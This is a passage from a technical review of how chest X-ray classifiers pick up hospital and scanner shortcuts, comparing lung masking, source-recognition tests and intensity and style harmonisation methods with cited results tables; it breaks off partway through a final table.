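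Sourget and colleagues trained networks on PadChest images, all from one hospital, with a black box over the lungs. These networks reached AUCs of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the X-ray view reached 0.72 and 0.60, so the networks had used additional information from the rest of the image. Their radiology resident identified only 2 of 35 cases in images without lungs, and one of those was an enlarged heart that the mask had left visible.

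### Tight and loose masks by finding

Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025) compared full images with two widths of mask. They used MedSAM, a general segmentation network trained on about 1.57 million medical images with masks, which outlines the structure inside a box it receives as a prompt. After fine-tuning on 204 radiographs from Airlangga University Hospital, it reached a Dice coefficient of about 0.98 on 44 others. They then applied it to 10,486 NIH images, trimmed each mask by 5 pixels and widened it again by 15 pixels (tight) or 50 pixels (loose). These are the mean AUCs over five random splits of the data:

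| Finding | ResNet50, full | ResNet50, tight | ResNet50, loose | DenseNet-121, full | DenseNet-121, tight | DenseNet-121, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.811 | 0.809 | 0.812 | 0.801 | 0.801 | 0.811 |
| Nodule | 0.724 | 0.724 | 0.724 | 0.718 | 0.720 | 0.721 |
| Pneumonia | 0.711 | 0.694 | 0.709 | 0.706 | 0.682 | 0.698 |
| Oedema | 0.916 | 0.906 | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.902 | 0.900 |
| Fibrosis | 0.809 | 0.798 | 0.802 | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.782 |
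| Average of the five | 0.794 | 0.786 | 0.792 | 0.783 | 0.777 | 0.782 |
| No finding | 0.772 | 0.769 | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.773 |

The tight mask reduced performance most for pneumonia, by 0.017 with one network and 0.024 with the other. Performance on masses and nodules barely fell. The loose mask recovered most of the loss for pneumonia, which suggests that some of the useful information lay just outside the tight border.

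Miao and colleagues calculated the "no finding" score as one minus the highest of the five disease probabilities, rather than training the networks to predict it as a separate label. They report that loose masks significantly improved performance on "no finding" with ResNet50, but performance fell slightly with DenseNet-121. Their significance test treats the five splits as independent, although all draw on the same images, so it probably overstates the certainty of the gain.

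They also split the data by image rather than by patient. The NIH collection averages 3.6 images per patient, so the same person may be in both the training and test sets. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate the AUCs, but expect the comparison between masks to hold because every version used the same splits. But the overlap may favour full images, which show more of the bones, implants and body outline by which a network could recognise a patient it has already seen. Because every image came from the NIH, the study also provides little evidence about whether masks help at a new hospital.

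Sourget and colleagues did test their PadChest networks on another source, the NIH images:

| Finding | Trained on full images | Trained on a box around the lungs | Trained on lungs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Pneumonia | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Partly collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

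The tight mask gave the worst results for four of the five findings. But all the NIH test images were full radiographs, so the networks trained on masked images were tested on a kind of image that was not in their training data. A fair comparison would mask the test images in the same way.

### What a tight mask discards

Doctors judge the size of the heart by comparing its width with that of the chest. A tight lung mask blacks out the heart, although the inner edges of the lungs still trace part of its outline. The mask may also black out lung tissue, because part of the left lung lies behind the heart. Pneumonia there appears as extra whiteness within the heart's shadow. Teixeira and colleagues' U-Net left out this overlap, so their classifiers could not have used it.

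Other signs lie at the edge of the lung. Fluid collects between the lung and the chest wall, usually in the lowest corners first, and a small pneumothorax may appear only as a thin dark strip along the rim. A mask whose edge is a few pixels too far inside the lung can remove either sign, so a box or a loose mask is safer for these findings.

### When disease hides the lung

A segmentation network learns to identify lungs as dark areas surrounded by lighter tissue. Fluid and dense pneumonia are nearly as white as that tissue, so the lung mask may leave out diseased areas. *Generalization Challenges in Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis Detection from Chest X-rays* (2022) reports that the first network tried, a public U-Net trained on 385 images, often missed one or both lungs and, in many images, failed on the diseased regions.

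*CF-Seg* (2025) compares automatic masks with outlines by expert radiologists in patients with fluid around the lungs. The lung volumes differed more on the right than on the left, perhaps because the heart already hides much of the left lung. The paper proposes generating a version of the radiograph in which the patient looks healthy, segmenting that, and using the mask on the original. This improved the masks substantially without changing the segmentation network, but it relies on the generator placing the hidden border correctly.

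As a simpler precaution, *A few-shot approach for COVID-19 screening in standard and portable chest X-ray* (2022) enlarges the box around the lungs by 5% in each dimension. It then extends the box downwards, to at most a square, because severe disease is most often in the lower lungs.

Automatic checks catch only some failures. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* discards masks of NIH images if their estimated Dice coefficient is below 0.7, and 98.8% passed. For other masks, it requires both lungs and the heart to be present, and the lungs to be side by side and fill between 10% and 70% of the image. A mask that omits the bottom of a diseased lung could meet all these conditions. Discarding the failures can also bias a study, because the patients it loses may be the sickest, and a hospital using the classifier would still have to diagnose them.

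### The outline as a clue

Blacking out the background leaves a silhouette of the lungs, and its shape can reveal the diagnosis even if the network uses nothing inside it. A large heart narrows the silhouette, and a mask that stops at dense disease cuts off part of it. Silhouettes may also differ between hospitals, because the patient's position and depth of breath affect the shape of the lungs.

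Sourget and colleagues used photographs of the eye to measure how strong this kind of clue can be. They trained networks to detect glaucoma from the optic disc alone, with the rest of the image blacked out, and reached an AUC of 0.78. When they slightly enlarged the masks of the glaucoma images and left the healthy ones unchanged, the AUC rose to 1.0. Disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma, so the networks had learned to use the size of the visible area as a shortcut.

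Sadre and colleagues anticipated the same problem in chest images, where blacking out the lungs leaves a lung-shaped hole, so they also blacked out a whole box. All five networks were less accurate with the box than with the hole. The lungs' outline may explain part of the difference, but the box also hid the heart and other tissue between the lungs.

A box crop avoids drawing the outline, but the lungs may still differ in size and position within the image. The tuberculosis researchers scaled all lungs to the same size and position because both often varied with the clinic, and so with the local rate of drug-resistant disease. But scaling removes a sign of emphysema, because overinflated lungs end up the same size as any others.

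## Recognising the source after text and background are gone

A lung crop removes most markers and burned-in text, but the tissue inside it has still passed through one hospital's detector, one manufacturer's processing and one team's file conversion. A source classifier can measure how much of this history a network can detect after a repair:

1. Label each image with its source and ignore the diagnosis.
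2. Take equally many images from each source.
3. Apply the repair, such as a lung crop, to every image.
4. Train a network to name the source, with all of a patient's images in either the training part or the test part.
5. Compare the test score with chance, which is 25% for four sources of equal size.

Step 4 keeps the network from naming the source by recognising a patient it has already seen.

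A high score proves that the repaired images still contain information about their source. A low score is weaker evidence that this information is gone, because a different network might detect it.

### Four collections cut down to the lungs

Dack and Dai ran this test on ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest. They drew 100,000 frontal images from each, saved them as JPEG files with the same compression setting and resized them to 512 × 512 pixels, then to 224 × 224 for training. They subtracted each image's mean grey value and divided by its standard deviation so that overall brightness and contrast could not reveal the source.

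A segmentation network marked 14 structures in each image, and Dack and Dai used its masks to make four versions of the data. The lung crop is the smallest box around both lungs, with black patches over the top corners of every image. The heart-and-lung version blacks out everything except the lungs, the lung roots, the heart and the aorta. The organ map shows only the masks, with none of the original grey values. The outline version shows only the edges of the masks, as white lines one pixel thick.

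They trained three networks on each version. Two were convolutional, and the third was a vision transformer, which cuts the image into squares and learns how they relate to one another. These are the average F1 scores, in percent:

| Version | AlexNet | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung crop with black corners | 97.82 | 99.28 | 95.43 |
| Heart and lungs only | 95.46 | 98.96 | 91.64 |
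| Organ outlines | 86.27 | 88.62 | 61.31 |
| Organ map | 85.49 | 86.59 | 68.37 |

ResNet50 made almost no mistakes in recognising the source from the lung crops. Text left visible around the black patches is unlikely to explain this, because F1 was 99.25 with patches 50 pixels wide and 99.15 with patches 70 pixels wide. Blacking out everything but the heart and lungs lowered F1 by only another 0.3 points.

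Recognising the source from the outlines is more surprising, since they look much alike to a person. Part of the explanation is that organs fill different shares of the image in different datasets. The left lung takes up 12.2% of the average CheXpert image and 16.8% of the average PadChest image. Within each dataset the standard deviation is about 4 percentage points, so if the areas are roughly normally distributed, this measurement alone would distinguish the two datasets about 70% of the time. A network can combine it with the size and position of 13 other structures. The outlines may also carry some trace of the original grey values, because segmentation software makes different errors on images with different contrast.

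On the same outline images, ResNet50 scored 88.62 and the transformer 61.31. Anyone who had tested only the transformer would have greatly underestimated how well a model can recognise the source from the outlines.

### What carries the signal

Dack and Dai then altered the images in several ways and trained ResNet50 again:

| Alteration | F1, lung crop | F1, heart and lungs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.28 | 98.96 |
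| 13 random intensity and texture transforms | 98.30 | 97.27 |
| Blending pairs of images (MixUp) | 97.62 | 98.21 |
| Transforms and MixUp combined | 95.96 | 95.06 |
| Patches shuffled | 97.81 | 96.13 |
| Pixels shuffled | 62.52 | 57.81 |
| Shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels | 97.35 | not tested |
| Shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels | 93.67 | not tested |

Patch shuffling cuts the image into squares and rearranges them, which breaks up the outline of the chest but keeps the texture within each square. F1 on the lung crops fell by only 1.5 points, so the network doesn't need the overall anatomy when it has the texture.

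Shuffling single pixels destroys the texture too. If the program shuffles each image in a new order, only the histogram remains, which records how often each grey value occurs. The score was then 62.52, halfway between chance and a perfect score. Normalising the images fixed the mean and spread of each histogram but not its shape, which the dataset compilers had already treated differently. For example, the JPEG version of MIMIC-CXR was histogram-equalised before release, while the NIH images were not. Dack and Dai had plotted the pixel values of whole datasets and found the curves quite similar after resizing, but pooled curves can look alike even if individual images differ.

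The 35-point gap between shuffled patches and shuffled pixels must come from how neighbouring pixels relate, which includes noise, sharpness and the edges of small structures. In the heart-and-lung images, even shuffled pixels reveal some anatomy, because the number of black pixels shows how large the organs are.

The network may recognise the source partly from detector noise, but the result at 32 × 32 pixels suggests that it can use other cues too. Shrinking a 512-pixel image to 32 pixels turns each 16 × 16 block into one pixel. This should average away nearly all the fine grain if the software smooths the image first, as many image libraries do, but plain bilinear interpolation computes each new pixel from only four old ones and keeps much of the grain. If the grain did disappear, the network had only the shapes of the organs and broad differences in brightness, such as how dark the lungs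 are compared with the heart. The organ maps, which contain only the shapes, scored 86.59 at a much higher resolution, so the brightness differences probably help.

The 13 transforms are a weaker test than they look. They include added noise, smoothing, sharpening, changes in contrast and small shifts in intensity. Most acted on a random half of the images, and the network could learn during training to ignore them. If the program normalised the images afterwards, as is usual, it also cancelled the intensity shifts exactly. Dack and Dai report that it made no difference whether they applied the transforms with a probability of 0.2 or 0.5. But their published settings vary the probability only for added noise and keep it at 0.5 for the rest, so the two runs were almost the same.

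They conclude that intensity and texture drive the recognition and that anatomical structure is largely irrelevant. The shuffling results support the claim about intensity and texture, but the claim about anatomy goes too far, because the organ maps contain no texture or X-ray intensities and still gave an F1 of 86.59. Images seem to contain several cues to their source, any one of which is enough for a network. Making the grey values of all four datasets identical would still leave the organ outlines as a cue.

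### Hiding the lungs instead

Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, had earlier done the reverse by covering the lungs. They used the NIH images, CheXpert, a Kaggle collection of 5,863 children's radiographs, and the GitHub COVID-19 collection, which then had 144 frontal images. They scaled each image to 360 pixels on its shorter side, blacked out a central square of 300 × 300 pixels, and trained AlexNet to identify which dataset each image came from.

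Because the GitHub collection was small, the researchers divided it into 11 parts and trained 11 networks, holding out a different part for testing each time. As far as the records allowed, they kept images uploaded by the same doctor in the same part, so that no network would be tested on images from a hospital included in its training data.

The networks distinguished NIH from GitHub images with an AUC of 0.928, and every other pair of datasets with an AUC of 0.987 or higher. They classified the source correctly for 93% of the NIH images and 94% of the children's images, but for only 88 of the 144 GitHub images (61%). The GitHub images came from many hospitals and publishers, so they had less in common. The networks also classified 94% of the CheXpert images correctly, but the counts imply that there were only 33 of these, each tested 11 times.

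Maguolo and Nanni suspected that the networks were using the images' proportions and contrast, so they trimmed the top and bottom of each image, evened out its local contrast, and used a smaller square of 240 pixels. The lowest AUC was still 0.921, although the networks now recognised only 59 of the GitHub images.

Their second experiment tested COVID-19 classifiers with the lungs still hidden. They trained networks to separate the GitHub images from two of the other collections, then tested them on held-out GitHub images and the third collection. A classifier that relied on the lungs should therefore have had an AUC of about 0.5. With the doctor-based division, the AUC was 0.68 when the third collection was the NIH's, 0.62 when it was CheXpert and 0.36 when it was the children's. The networks labelled nearly every image as COVID-19. They had apparently learned what the other two training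 collections looked like and labelled anything different as COVID-19, and the children's images differed most from those collections.

Maguolo and Nanni call their results a minimum, because the black square also hides traces of the source in the lungs. Dack and Dai tested for such traces with images that show only the heart and lungs. Together, the two studies show that a dataset can be recognised from either the heart and lungs or the area outside the square.

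The area around the lungs also contains medical information. In *MultiCOVID*, networks that diagnosed patients from whole images, lungs alone or images without lungs were all 67% to 74% accurate. The researchers point to heart size as a useful sign outside the lungs, and to oxygen tubes and catheters as misleading ones. Catheters might also help a network recognise a collection with many intensive care patients.

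### Source traces in the features of foundation models

Many newer classifiers start from a foundation model, a network pretrained on a large image collection. The model converts each radiograph into an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers, and a small classifier learns to predict disease from that list. If the embedding reveals the source, every classifier built on it can use that information.

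In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) measured how far 18 public models agree on which images are similar. For each of 2,500 chest radiographs, they listed the ten images with the most similar embeddings in each model. Two models shared only 9% of these neighbours on average. An untrained network shared 3.6% with the trained models, about nine times the overlap expected by chance.

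Agreement between the models depended more on the source dataset and the view than on the patient's condition. This suggests that the source influences the embeddings, but it is only indirect evidence that a classifier could identify the source from them. There is more direct evidence for EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) cites earlier work in which the dataset was identified perfectly from the features of EEG foundation models.

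Two studies of brain MRI (magnetic resonance imaging) suggest checking whether the source can be identified without pretraining before concluding that pretraining teaches such models to recognise it. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) trains linear probes to identify the scanning site from the features of a pretrained model, from those of an untrained one and from the raw image. In the brain scans of *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, the raw image revealed the site about as well as the features did, so the model had only preserved information already in the image. Where the information comes from matters to anyone who hopes to fix the problem by changing the pretraining, but a disease classifier built on the features can use it either way.

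### Separating the hospital from the file and the patients

Each of the four datasets Dack and Dai used comes from one hospital and was compiled by one team. Their source classifier could have recognised the X-ray equipment, the way the team prepared the files or the kind of patient the hospital admits, and its F1 of 99.28 is compatible with any of these.

Saving every image as a JPEG removes the most obvious difference between the files, but images that were already JPEGs can keep faint traces of the 8 × 8 pixel blocks used in their earlier compression. The CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR images were already JPEGs, so Dack and Dai compressed them a second time, while they compressed the NIH and PadChest PNGs only once. The same limit applies to *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022), which combined 5,000 pneumonia images from MIMIC-CXR with 5,000 healthy ones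 from the NIH and converted them all to JPEG so that the format would not reveal the diagnosis.

Existing collections allow a cleaner test of whether a network detects how image files were prepared. The RSNA set consists of NIH images that are also in ChestX-ray14, and MIMIC-CXR exists in both DICOM and JPEG versions. If a network can tell two versions of the same hospital's images apart after both go through the same conversion, it must be detecting differences in how the files were prepared.

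Researchers need several hospitals in one data release to test whether a network recognises the hospital itself. *ReXGradient-160K* (2025) describes a collection that records the institution and manufacturer for each examination. *ReXVQA* (2025), which builds on that collection, reports that each manufacturer's equipment appears in all four of its American health systems. A researcher can therefore compare two hospitals that use the same make of machine, or two makes within one health system. Zech and colleagues had already found that a network could perfectly separate two departments of Mount Sinai, so recognition does not require images compiled by different groups.

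Differences between the patients are harder to rule out as an explanation. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) used only PA views from the same four datasets, which removed differences in the share of bedside AP films. Their DenseNet-161 still identified the source of at least 99.9% of the images from three of the datasets and 89.7% of those from CheXpert. Recognition therefore does not depend on the share of AP films alone, though these images still had their text and markers.

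Their tables also show how much the patients differ. People over 65 make up 62.6% of the PadChest sample, 32.3% of the CheXpert sample and 11.9% of the NIH sample. MIMIC-CXR gave no ages. Given equal numbers of images from the three datasets with ages, someone who knew only whether a patient was under 40, between 40 and 65, or older could name the dataset correctly 50% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Across all four datasets, someone who knew only which of six diagnostic labels an image had could name the dataset correctly 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

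Neither figure comes near 99%, so age and diagnosis can't explain most of the source classifiers' performance on images with full grey values. They could explain a fair part of the results for organ maps, because age, sex and heart disease all change the shape of the organs. One could test this by selecting patients from each source who match in age, sex, view and diagnosis, then retraining the source classifier on their images. Even matched patients may differ in how ill they are, which few datasets record.

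*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* shows how hard it is to remove every difference. The researchers excluded children and low-resolution images taken from PDF files, and they segmented and cropped the lungs, but their networks still used traces of the source to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia. They suggest that sicker patients may have been lying down, or that a COVID-19 ward may have had its own X-ray machine. In the second case, the trace comes from the equipment, but only because of how the hospital sorted its patients.

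A further control checks the procedure itself by randomly dividing the patients of one dataset into two made-up sources and training the classifier to tell them apart. The classifier should score 50%, and a higher score would mean that something has leaked between the training and test images.

### Information present and information used

A network may be able to recognise the source without using it for diagnosis. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022) makes this point about patients' age. A classifier can't use age as a shortcut unless its features contain it, but finding age in the features doesn't prove the classifier relies on it. For fluid around the lungs, reliance on age grew as the researchers strengthened the correlation between age and disease in the training images. For acne in skin images, the correlation with age was far stronger, yet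 they found no shortcut. Perhaps acne is easy enough to see that age adds little.

Zech and colleagues found support for the same point about hospitals when they changed only the pneumonia rates. The source was presumably equally recognisable in all five cohorts, but it helped predict pneumonia only in the unbalanced ones, and the internal and Indiana results diverged only in those cohorts.

A source classifier alone can't show that a disease classifier is taking a shortcut. Sourget and colleagues likewise regard their masking tests as measuring the risk of shortcut learning rather than proving that it has occurred. Evidence that a disease classifier uses a shortcut has to come from testing that classifier itself, for instance by swapping markers or by comparing its AUC within each hospital to its AUC on pooled data from all the hospitals.

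A disease classifier that uses no shortcuts may still fail at a new hospital. If that hospital's software sharpens images more, the classifier may label normal lung markings as disease, even though it has never used the hospital as a clue. A source classifier responds both to differences like this and to those that serve as shortcuts, without distinguishing between them.

It is still useful for judging repairs, because a shortcut disappears if the source really becomes unrecognisable. But recognition has to fall a long way. In the mixed test set of Zech and colleagues, a rule that ranks patients by hospital alone has an AUC of about 0.86 when it always recognises the hospital. If it instead recognises a share a of the images from each hospital, the formula for that rule gives

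AUC ≈ 0.5 + 0.357 × (2a − 1).

The AUC is 0.85 at 99% recognition, 0.79 at 90% and 0.71 at 80%. A repair that lowers the accuracy of a two-hospital source classifier from 99% to 90% therefore removes less than a fifth of the shortcut's contribution to the AUC.

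## Evening out intensity and style across scanners

Cropping an image to the lungs leaves the grey values inside them unchanged, and a network can use those values to identify the image's source. Harmonisation makes images from different scanners more alike in intensity, contrast or texture. It can weaken a shortcut, and it can also help a classifier that uses no shortcuts work on unfamiliar images from a new hospital.

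### Why two scanners render the same chest differently

Suppose 800, 400, 200 and 100 units of X-rays get through four parts of a chest. A linear detector outputs values in proportion to these amounts, so the steps between them are 400, 200 and 100. A logarithmic detector outputs their logarithms, so the steps are equal. The linear image therefore uses most of its grey range for the lungs and little for dense tissue, such as the area behind the heart.

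Doubling the exposure doubles every value from a linear detector and adds a constant to every value from a logarithmic one. It also makes the image less grainy; quadrupling the dose halves the relative noise. The manufacturer's sharpening and contrast settings add further differences.

The display window can matter as much as the detector. In *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a breast density classifier on mammograms from one machine and tested it on another. Its AUC was 0.52 when they scaled the full range of pixel values and 0.80 when they first clipped each image's values to its display window. They note that radiologists often adjust the window by hand, and that X-ray images, unlike CT scans, have no universal scale of pixel values.

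If the software ignores the header field that marks an image as a negative, the lungs come out white.

### Three manufacturers at two Spanish hospitals

Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, tried to separate the effect of the hospital from that of the machine. They trained a network to detect COVID-19 on 300 images from a Fujifilm machine in Santander. They tested it on images from a hospital in Torrelavega, taken with the same model of Fujifilm machine and with Carestream and General Electric (GE) machines. Each test set had 94 images, half of them showing COVID-19.

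| Test images | Detector response | Drop in AUC from the internal test |
|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm, Torrelavega | Logarithmic | 0.098 |
| Carestream, Torrelavega | Logarithmic | 0.189 |
| GE, Torrelavega | Linear | 0.335 |

On the GE images, the network did no better than chance. The researchers conclude that a network can carry over between machines with the same type of response but not between types. The first part seems too strong, since the network still had a loss of 0.189 between machines of the same type. The GE machine was the only linear one, and its processing also differed from that of the other two, so nobody can say how much of the extra loss came from the response. The test sets are also small, and the patient counts imply that the 94 Carestream images came from only 44 people.

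The drop occurred because the network was tested on images unlike those it had learned from. It is not evidence of a scanner shortcut. The network could not have learned to associate a manufacturer with the disease, because all the training images came from one machine.

When the researchers grouped the test images by the features the network computed, the groups matched the three manufacturers, not the diagnoses. Fujifilm images from the two hospitals were mixed together. Cropping the images to their centre to exclude metal markers gave the same groups. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues propose training a separate classifier for each model of machine, which would need enough labelled images from each model.

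They only scaled the pixel values to the range 0 to 1, which cannot turn a linear response into a logarithmic one. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether a better correction would have worked on the GE images.

### Contrast and sharpness as shortcuts for COVID-19

A difference between scanners becomes a shortcut when one scanner's patients are more often ill. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, built a test for this that needs no disease classifier. They randomly divided 46,894 normal images from MIMIC-CXR into two groups and changed the contrast of one group. A network trained to tell the groups apart could learn only contrast, since neither group had any disease. They trained a second network the same way on sharpness.

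The researchers next tested both networks on COVID-19 data from Henry Ford Health in the US, where the positive and negative images came from the same hospitals and months. A network that responds only to contrast or sharpness should score about 0.5 on these data. The DenseNet versions scored 0.48 for contrast and 0.56 for sharpness. When they altered the images of one class, both networks separated the classes perfectly.

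They then applied the networks to other COVID-19 collections. On COVIDx, the AUC for separating positive from negative images was 0.81 by contrast and 0.84 by sharpness. On three collections curated by medical professionals, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. Synthetic radiographs could also be told apart from real ones, almost perfectly by contrast, so adding them to only one class could let a classifier use these differences to separate the classes.

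Disease classifiers trained on the two kinds of data behaved very differently:

| Training data | Internal AUC | University of Wisconsin | BIMCV | MIDRC (several US hospitals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The shortcuts were in COVIDx, not in the Henry Ford images. The table doesn't prove that contrast and sharpness caused the collapse, because the classes in COVIDx also differ in markers and text. If the positive images in COVIDx show more visible disease, the white patches in the lungs may themselves alter contrast. The Henry Ford check makes this less likely to be the main explanation but doesn't rule it out.

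### Changing the grey values

The mildest correction shifts and stretches each image. If X is a pixel value, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the image, and μ_ref and σ_ref are the chosen targets, standardisation gives

X′ = (σ_ref/σ)(X − μ) + μ_ref.

This undoes a change of exposure for either type of detector, except for its effect on noise. It cannot undo a nonlinear difference, such as that between the linear and logarithmic responses, or correct an image with inverted grayscale.

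Standardising intensity also leaves texture unchanged, because it shifts and stretches every pixel value in the same way, which cannot change how neighbours are arranged. For example, the pixel rows 0 0 1 1 and 0 1 0 1 both have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Standardising them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 gives −1 −1 1 1 and −1 1 −1 1, so the first row is still coarse and the second still fine.

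Histogram matching can correct nonlinear differences in intensity between scanners. Let F(x) be the share of pixels in the image with value x or lower, and G(y) the same for a reference image. Each value x becomes the lowest y for which G(y) is at least F(x). Suppose an image has the five pixels 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the reference has 0, 0, 100, 200 and 250. Then 10 and 20 become 0, 30 becomes 100, 40 becomes 200 and 50 becomes 250. Histogram equalisation is the same procedure with a flat reference histogram.

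Matching can make the same tissue look darker when more of the lung is white. If the patient in the example had pneumonia and the five pixels were 10, 40, 40, 50 and 50, F(40) would be 0.6 instead of 0.8, and 40 would become 100 instead of 200. Computing one curve per scanner from many patients avoids this for the individual, but if that scanner's patients are sicker than the reference patients, the curve will darken all of their images. Matching also doesn't help with texture, since the two rows above have identical histograms.

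Lu and colleagues limit the correction to a smooth curve, which they apply in N steps to pixel values between 0 and 1:

Iₙ = Iₙ₋₁ + αₙ Iₙ₋₁(1 − Iₙ₋₁), with αₙ between −1 and 1.

A small network sets the α values for each image. The curve changes all pixels of equal brightness in the same way, so it can't add a lesion in one spot. But the network is trained partly on the disease labels, so it could in principle learn to brighten the images of sick patients.

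On mammograms from the second machine, the curve raised the AUC from 0.80 to 0.89. On those from a third machine, the AUC was 0.90 with or without the curve. For pneumonia, Lu and colleagues used RSNA images from two scanners, which they told apart by pixel size. The curve raised precision from 55% to 71% and lowered recall from 97% to 73%. The test set had 100 ill and 100 healthy patients, so the classifier correctly cleared about 22 healthy patients without the curve and 70 with it, but missed 24 more ill patients. Much of this change could come from a shift in the classification threshold. An AUC would help show whether it does, but Lu and colleagues report only precision and recall for pneumonia.

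### Correcting one frequency band at a time

Texture requires a method that treats fine and coarse detail separately. Philipsen, Maduskar and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Computer-aided Detection of Tuberculosis in Chest Radiographs Using Energy Normalization*, blur an image by increasing amounts and subtract each version from the one before. The differences are frequency bands: the first contains noise and sharp edges, and later ones contain ribs and larger structures. If Bᵢ is a band and L the most blurred version, the original is L + ΣBᵢ. The corrected image is

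L + Σ(rᵢ/eᵢ)Bᵢ,

where eᵢ is the standard deviation of the band in this image and rᵢ its average in a set of reference images. An image with too little fine detail has a small e₁, so the program amplifies its first band. *CT Reconstruction Kernels and the Effect of Pre- and Post-Processing* uses a CT version that repeats the step until all the ratios lie between 0.95 and 1.05. For chest films, the program does it first for the centre of the image, then finds the lungs and the tissue between them and repeats it there.

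Philipsen and colleagues tested this with CAD4TB, a program that detects tuberculosis, on 200 images from each of three countries. The program had been trained on images taken with the make of machine used in Zambia.

| Test images | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|
| Zambia | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| The Gambia | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| United Kingdom | 0.47 | 0.84 |

The gains in The Gambia and the UK were significant. A year later, *Localized energy-based normalization of medical images* (Philipsen, Maduskar and colleagues, 2015) reported an average AUC of 0.85 for tuberculosis, compared with 0.72 and 0.79 for two other normalisation methods.

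Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Homogenization of multi-institutional chest x-ray images in various data transformation schemes*, repeated the comparison with a modern network. They trained it to detect tuberculosis on images from one site and tested it at six others, five of which used computed radiography instead of a digital panel. In the table, range scaling stretches the intensities between each image's 2nd and 98th percentiles, so a bright letter doesn't set the scale. "Lung statistics" are means and standard deviations calculated from the lungs alone.

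| Correction | F1, training site | Average F1, six other sites | Average recall, six other sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range scaling | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Standardisation | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Standardisation, lung statistics | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| By frequency band | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| By frequency band, lung statistics | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Testing only on data from the training site would hardly have distinguished the methods. The scores printed for individual sites average 0.42 for standardisation and 0.70 for the last row, so small differences in the table mean little. F1 and recall also fall if the classifier's outputs merely shift at a new site, because the threshold was set at the training site. But the last method also had the smallest gap between the ROC curves for the training site and those for the other sites.

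Kim and colleagues then measured 93 properties of the corrected lungs. Standardisation aligned the overall brightness statistics but not the texture measures, as we would expect from the two rows of pixels. Correction by band aligned both. *Adaptive Normalization Enhances the Generalization of Deep Learning Model* (2025) states that standardisation consistently does better than simple scaling on new chest X-ray data, but the two methods differed little at these six sites.

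Band correction can also weaken signs of disease. Scarring adds fine lines to the lungs, which raises e₁, so the program reduces the whole band. The tuberculosis results suggest that the benefit outweighs this loss for tuberculosis, at least when the scanners differ a lot.

### Exchanging and randomising style

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude A, its strength, and a phase φ, its position. Fourier exchange takes some amplitudes from a reference image and keeps the phases:

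x′ = inverse transform of [M·A_ref + (1 − M)·A]e^{iφ}.

M is 1 for the broadest waves and 0 for the rest. The phases don't change, so the outlines stay roughly in place, while broad brightness and contrast come from the other image. Noise and sharpness lie mostly in the fine waves, which this version doesn't exchange. A large white area in one lung contributes to the broad waves, so exchanging amplitudes with a healthy patient's image may fade it.

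Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, question whether harmonisation should match absolute amplitude. They trained classifiers on CheXpert and grouped images from four collections by their spectra. When they grouped images by the shape of the spectrum, meaning the balance between broad and fine waves, the AUC varied between groups up to nearly twice as much as between random groups. Grouping by absolute strength produced little more variation than random grouping. They recommend that harmonisation match the shape, but they did not test a method that does. Because they pooled the four collections, grouping by spectrum may have partly separated the images by hospital, though the AUC also varied between groups within single collections.

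Style randomisation takes the opposite approach and makes scanner differences useless instead of removing them. During training, the program gives each image a randomly chosen style while its disease label stays the same. A common tool is adaptive instance normalisation, which gives image or feature map X₁ the mean and standard deviation of X₂:

σ(X₂)(X₁ − μ(X₁))/σ(X₁) + μ(X₂).

Standardising an image's pixels to a changing mean and standard deviation can't alter its texture, but doing the same to the outputs of a network's filters can. For example, the average output of a filter that detects fine edges reflects how much fine edge the image contains, so changing that average imitates a sharper or softer scanner. MixStyle blends the means and standard deviations of filter outputs between two training images.

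Zunaed, Haque and Hasan (2023), in *Learning to Generalize towards Unseen Domains via a Content-Aware Style Invariant Model*, randomise both pixels and filter outputs, and penalise the network if its prediction changes with the style. They trained several methods on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR together and tested them on three other collections. These are the average AUCs:

| Method | BRAX | NIH | VinDr-CXR |
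|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.731 | 0.811 | 0.848 |
| Fourier exchange | 0.749 | 0.815 | 0.868 |
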